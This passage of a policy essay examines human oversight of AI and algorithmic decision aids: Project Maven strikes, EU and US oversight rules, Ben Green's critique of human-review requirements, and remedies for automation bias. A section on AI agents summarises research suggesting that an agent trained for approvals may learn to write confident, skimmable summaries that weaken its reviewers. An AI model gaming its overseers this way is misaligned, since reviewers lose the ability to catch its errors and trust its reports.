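In a study for Airwars published in November 2026, Shabibi looked for an effect of Maven over a longer period. Advocates of military AI say it makes targeting more accurate. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the military introduced Maven's computer vision in Somalia in December 2017, after training the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven's introduction with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results.

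| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average toll. The rise from one in seven (roughly 9 of 64 strikes) to about one in five (31 of 153) is weak evidence that strikes became less accurate, because the difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3).

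Even a clear difference would not show that Maven caused it. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement that strikes there be nearly certain not to harm civilians. The looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the higher toll. Maven might also have added to the number of strikes by finding more targets, and a comparison of deaths per strike would miss that part of its effect. To separate these influences, researchers would have to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

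Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), which The Intercept published jointly with Airwars, found no evidence that the Maven software reduced harm. This conclusion fits the data and is more cautious than the title, which is accurate but may lead readers to infer that Maven caused the rise. The study does not rule out a benefit, since deaths might have risen further without the software, and it does not measure whether officers deferred to what Maven showed them.

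During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men were killed and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He says they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim that the attack had harmed civilians. Maven's detection of the vehicle was correct, so if Barakat's account is true, the mistake was to treat the occupants as a threat. It is unclear why the commander did so.

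### Checking results after a strike

Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses and has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies the way a military already works can produce the same errors faster. A force that does not study the effects of its strikes cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

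Lewis's argument also explains why the claims about Maven are hard to test. An army cannot judge whether its staff trust the software too much without knowing how often its targets are wrong. Checking strikes afterward can expose an error before it is repeated. By the end of the first month, American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets. Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so AI suppliers do not provide them.

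After Minab, the military delayed this kind of check. It normally reviews a strike in three stages, and the last is a broad analysis of satellite images and other intelligence, usually by the DIA. The first two were complete within a week, but according to Cohen, nobody had ordered the third by early July. Sources told CNN that Central Command had also let investigators interview only a handful of officers, although the interviews might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed a more thorough and independent inquiry.

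CNN's sources suggested that politics was a factor. In 2025 a third-stage review of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" the country's nuclear capabilities. The White House was furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. His successors have reason to be wary of reviewing a strike that the president denies.

The investigator submitted a report on Minab to Central Command in April. In late November 2026, almost nine months after the strike on the school, the Pentagon had still not published its findings. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

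## Laws that require a human to make the decision

Governments have mostly responded to the risk of algorithmic errors by requiring a person to review the output. Four sets of European and American rules take this approach, but none specifies how many errors the reviewer must catch. The most detailed, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, will not apply to police and immigration systems until December 2027.

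| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to understand, override and stop high-risk systems | Adopted, but does not yet apply | Military, defence and national security; police and immigration may escape the two-person check on biometric matches |
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | No significant decision based solely on automated processing | Applies | Consent, contracts and specific legal authority; a separate directive covers police |
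| US memorandum M-25-21 | Safeguards for AI that is a principal basis for decisions about rights or safety | Applies to federal agencies | Tools an agency classes as not high-impact; waivers |
| US military directive and the 2023 Political Declaration | Human judgment over the use of force; training against automation bias | The directive is Pentagon policy; the declaration is voluntary | The directive concerns weapons, not all software that proposes targets |

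### What the AI Act demands

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in policing, immigration and border control. Developers must design them so that the person in charge can interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article also requires that this person be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which it calls automation bias.

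Being aware of the risk of overreliance may do little to prevent it. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire alert said afterwards that the alert alone was not enough. Regulators will also struggle to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional methods cannot easily test a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a system has a warning and an override button, but to find out whether people use the button at the right time, someone has to show them wrong outputs and record what they do. Article 14 does not expressly require this kind of test.

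Spanish police may raise a VioGén risk score but not lower it. This rule is meant to protect victims of domestic violence, but it could conflict with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which provides for reviewers who can "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The article applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so if VioGén counts as high-risk, Spain could argue that letting police only raise scores is appropriate because a wrongly lowered score could lead to a woman's death.

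The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of face recognition. Officials may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person catches half the false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 25 of every 100 false matches will get past both. If they compare the same two photographs and the same resemblance misleads both, up to 50 will. The check therefore works best when the second person consults other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time.

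National or EU law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, immigration, border control and asylum. A false match is most likely to lead to arrest or deportation in these areas.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Law enforcement systems would otherwise have had to comply from August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Public authorities that already use a system when the duties begin have until August 2030, unless the system's design changes significantly. A police force that introduces a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before Article 14 applies. The regulation also weakened a training duty already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood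 AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24* bases the military exclusion partly on international law. If a European army built its own version of Lavender, the duty to verify targets would still apply, but Article 14 would not. The limits of the national security exclusion are less clear. According to a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which is ordinary police work.

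### Scores that decide in practice

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Read literally, the article lets an agency avoid the restriction by having an employee approve every output. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to meet their payments, and lenders use the score to decide on loans.

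The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA's score met this test because the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". If scoring did not count as a decision, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, people would lose rights that depend on Article 22, including the right to meaningful information about the logic behind the result. The law firm Bristows adds in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

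By this reasoning, an official's signature would not be enough if the official nearly always follows the software. Spanish officers accept VioGén's score 95% of the time, so the score itself might count as a decision. But the judgment interprets the GDPR, and a separate directive with similar restrictions covers police work, so courts would have to decide whether the same test applies.

Like any acceptance rate, a test based on how often people follow a score also doesn't measure whether they were right to follow or override it. Suppose an aid is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and an agency tells its staff to override 200 outputs at random to show that they exercise judgment. On average, they will fix 20 errors and reject 180 correct outputs, so wrong decisions will rise from 100 to 260 even though the agency will look less automated.

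The European Commission has proposed to move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise between member states appeared to drop the change. The proposal was in the same package as the delay to the AI Act, but the two parts had "diverged sharply" by June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Only the AI part is known to have become law.

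### Homeland Security's reading of M-25-21

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets requirements for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI. AI counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. Agencies must assess the AI's effects on privacy and civil rights, train their staff, and offer affected people an appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards.

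The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) says several of its tools do not meet this definition because its staff do not rely fully on their output. Froude, a research analyst at the legal organisation Democracy Forward, gives the example of surveillance towers on the border, whose software determines whether a detected object is probably a person and alerts agents. The department says the software "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

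The memorandum's wording supports Froude. It refers to "a principal basis", not the only one, so an alert can qualify even if an agent decides what to do on arrival. Her broader claim, that nobody can judge independently after seeing an output, is too strong. An agent on the spot can see whether anyone is there, and the judge in Dane County would have decided most cases the same way without a score. The claim is more convincing for her other example, ELITE, because an officer testified that he did not know what data its recommendations were based on.

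The department's reading also weakens the human review it relies on, because once DHS classifies a tool as not high-impact, the memorandum no longer requires the department to train the people who review the tool's output. DHS does not apply this argument to every tool. It rated the face recognition app Mobile Fortify as high-impact.

### Military rules

A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In May 2026 Kahn and colleagues still cited it as the policy that ensures human oversight. But the directive is about weapons, while Maven is software that helps staff find and choose targets. The phrase also does not specify how long a commander must look at a target or what evidence the commander must see.

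The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, also from 2023, urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it is not legally binding. A draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons from May 2025 calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. This is more demanding than training, because an army cannot detect the bias without measuring what its staff do.

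Training would also do little about pressure from superiors. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders who ordered the Minab strike bypassed correct warnings in a rush to supply targets.

### Ben Green's argument

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and argues against them in four steps.

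1. **The policies assume that people can catch errors.** Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. They rarely cite evidence that such review works, and none defines "meaningful".
2. **The evidence suggests that people often cannot.** Police in London judged face recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges do override risk scores, but often to detain more people, and more often to the disadvantage of Black defendants.
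3. **The requirement makes flawed tools acceptable.** An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate tool by promising that someone will correct it. In the *Loomis* case, the Wisconsin court approved a sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the COMPAS score. Green objects that a score that never changes a decision is useless, while one that improves decisions must change some of them.
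4. **The blame moves to the operator.** After Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, the companies behind the software blamed the people who used it. Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that face recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The second step is too sweeping. The judge in Dane County mostly did better than the score alone would have. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff near Pittsburgh overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also treats overrides that increase detention as harmful, but whether an override was a mistake depends on what the defendant would have done if released.

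The third and fourth steps could hold even if human reviewers caught most errors, because an agency could still cite their presence to defend a tool it should not have bought. Green shows that agencies make this defence, but not that they would have abandoned the tools without it.

### Green's proposed replacement

Green would require agencies to justify a tool before they use it. An agency would first write a report showing that the tool does not cross a "red line", such as violating fundamental rights. The agency would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far people can trust the algorithm.

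Green would automate most of the work if a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. Green would have people decide without the algorithm if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people would decide alone unless experiments showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. Developers would run these experiments first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the tool. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor its staff afterwards.

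The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the process they already use to publish draft regulations and respond to comments.

This would have exposed some of the problems in earlier cases. Chicago could not have introduced four more versions of its list without evaluation if each had required a new report. ICE would have had to explain publicly why it removed the recommendation to release. But approving the first version of a tool achieves little unless later changes also need approval.

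The proposal has several difficulties. Laboratory results may not carry over to real decisions, especially if officials face penalties for overriding the software. Armies and intelligence agencies cannot publish everything about how they choose targets, so a closed committee would have to replace public review. Voters may also approve a harsh or discriminatory tool, which is why Green needs the red lines, but people disagree about where to draw them. Local bans are easy to evade, as police in Austin and San Francisco showed. If a tool would make better decisions than officials do alone, each month of review delays that improvement.

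### How AI agents may weaken their reviewers

AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little human direction, give a reviewer far more to check than a single score does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who must approve one request after another gradually stops reading them. The person also does less of the underlying work and so loses the skill needed to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that operators become less prepared to take over as machines do more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a similar condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before a visible failure.

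Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which ten are wrong. An alert reviewer approves the 90 right ones and one wrong one, while a tired reviewer approves the 90 and eight wrong ones. The approval rate rises from 91% to 98%, although the agent has not improved. If the developer then trains the agent to get more approvals, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next review more superficial.

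Mitchell and colleagues' work is a position paper, not a trial. Much of its evidence concerns programmers who supervise coding agents, or people who write and learn with AI. In the longest government records, which cover simpler tools, officials did not defer to the tools more over time. American judges relied less on risk scores over the years, but they still heard cases and set bail themselves. An intelligence analyst who only approves an agent's reports would not get that kind of practice.

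Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for a user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Speed also causes problems for the law. Article 14 requires a "stop" button or something similar, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work when agents take irreversible actions.

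### Evidence on remedies

Researchers have tested several ways to make people more critical of a decision aid, with mixed results. One of the more promising is to have people decide before they see the output. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of an algorithm, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Everyone in the aircraft survey answered before seeing the advice, so the survey cannot show how much deciding first helps, but it does show that people who decide first can still switch to wrong advice. Deciding first also suits some officials better than others. A judge can choose bail conditions before seeing a score, but a detective has no name to consider until the face recognition software supplies one.

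Evidence against a recommendation has to be hard for the reviewer to ignore, because Skitka's students mostly followed wrong recommendations even with accurate instruments on the same screen. Jovchevski and colleagues propose "reflection machines", which prompt users to reconsider a decision, and "defeaters", which give them reasons to doubt an output. Explanations of how the algorithm reached its result are less useful. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones.

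Requiring officials to give written reasons only when they override a recommendation can discourage both good and bad overrides, just as having to type corrections discouraged both good and bad corrections in Beck and colleagues' study. The agency near Pittsburgh requires both a written justification and a supervisor's approval for some overrides. Requiring reasons for acceptances too would remove this imbalance, but hurried officials might paste the same sentence into every file.

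The evidence for training is weak, even though the Political Declaration relies on it. A lecture did not help Skitka's students, and the West Point cadets' better results may have had other causes. Changing what the software displays may help more. In a 1992 simulator experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 75% of pilots using an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine on its recommendation, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. A 2010 review they cite found that automation bias is stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis. Mobile Identify gives local officers a specific recommendation on whether to contact ICE.

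Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. This measures overreliance directly, and it might keep reviewers alert, since people check an aid more when its accuracy varies. But an agency needs many planted errors to get a precise estimate. If an officer catches 10 out of 20, the true rate could be from about 30% to 70%. If a unit catches 200 out of 400, the range narrows to roughly 45% to 55%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and a supervisor has to remove them before anyone acts on them. For arrests and air strikes, invented practice files would be safer than false entries among real cases.

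An audit should cover the outputs that officials accepted as well as those they overrode. Suppose a decision aid produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong, and an official overrides 50 of the 1,000 at random. An auditor who checks only the overrides will find that about 45 of them rejected correct outputs, and may tell the official to trust the software more. The auditor will miss the 95 or so wrong outputs that the official accepted.

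Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviews take and whether disagreement falls as reviewers tire. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees. Staff who know the target review time may learn to wait a few seconds before clicking "approve". None of these experiments tested a remedy on officials making real decisions to arrest, detain or attack.

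### Why keep a person in the decision

A person can learn facts that a system lacks. The Public Safety Assessment counts a missed hearing the same way whether the defendant fled or was in hospital, but a judge can ask why the defendant missed it.

Officials also have to decide things that no prediction can settle. A score may correctly put a defendant at high risk of missing court, but a judge can still release him for a few days to see his dying mother. Green criticizes human review but accepts that decisions that depend on individual circumstances need human judgment. He objects to using a human reviewer as an excuse for a bad tool.

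Another reason to require a human decision is that a person can be held responsible for it. A court can ask a detective why he arrested someone and, as the Kentucky ruling shows, may let the victim sue him, but it cannot question a score. Holding an official responsible is fair, however, only if he had the time, information and authority to decide differently. An Israeli officer with 20 seconds for each target had little opportunity to do so, and most of the responsibility belongs to the commanders who accepted such short checks.

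Officials can use discretion to treat people more harshly as well as more leniently, as the Kentucky judges' treatment of Black defendants suggests. A law could reduce this danger by making it easier to override the software in one direction than in the other. VioGén already works this way. In detention cases, officials could be free to release someone against the software's recommendation but required to justify detaining someone against it. Some of the people released would miss court or commit crimes, so legislators would have to decide how many such cases they would accept to prevent one needless detention.
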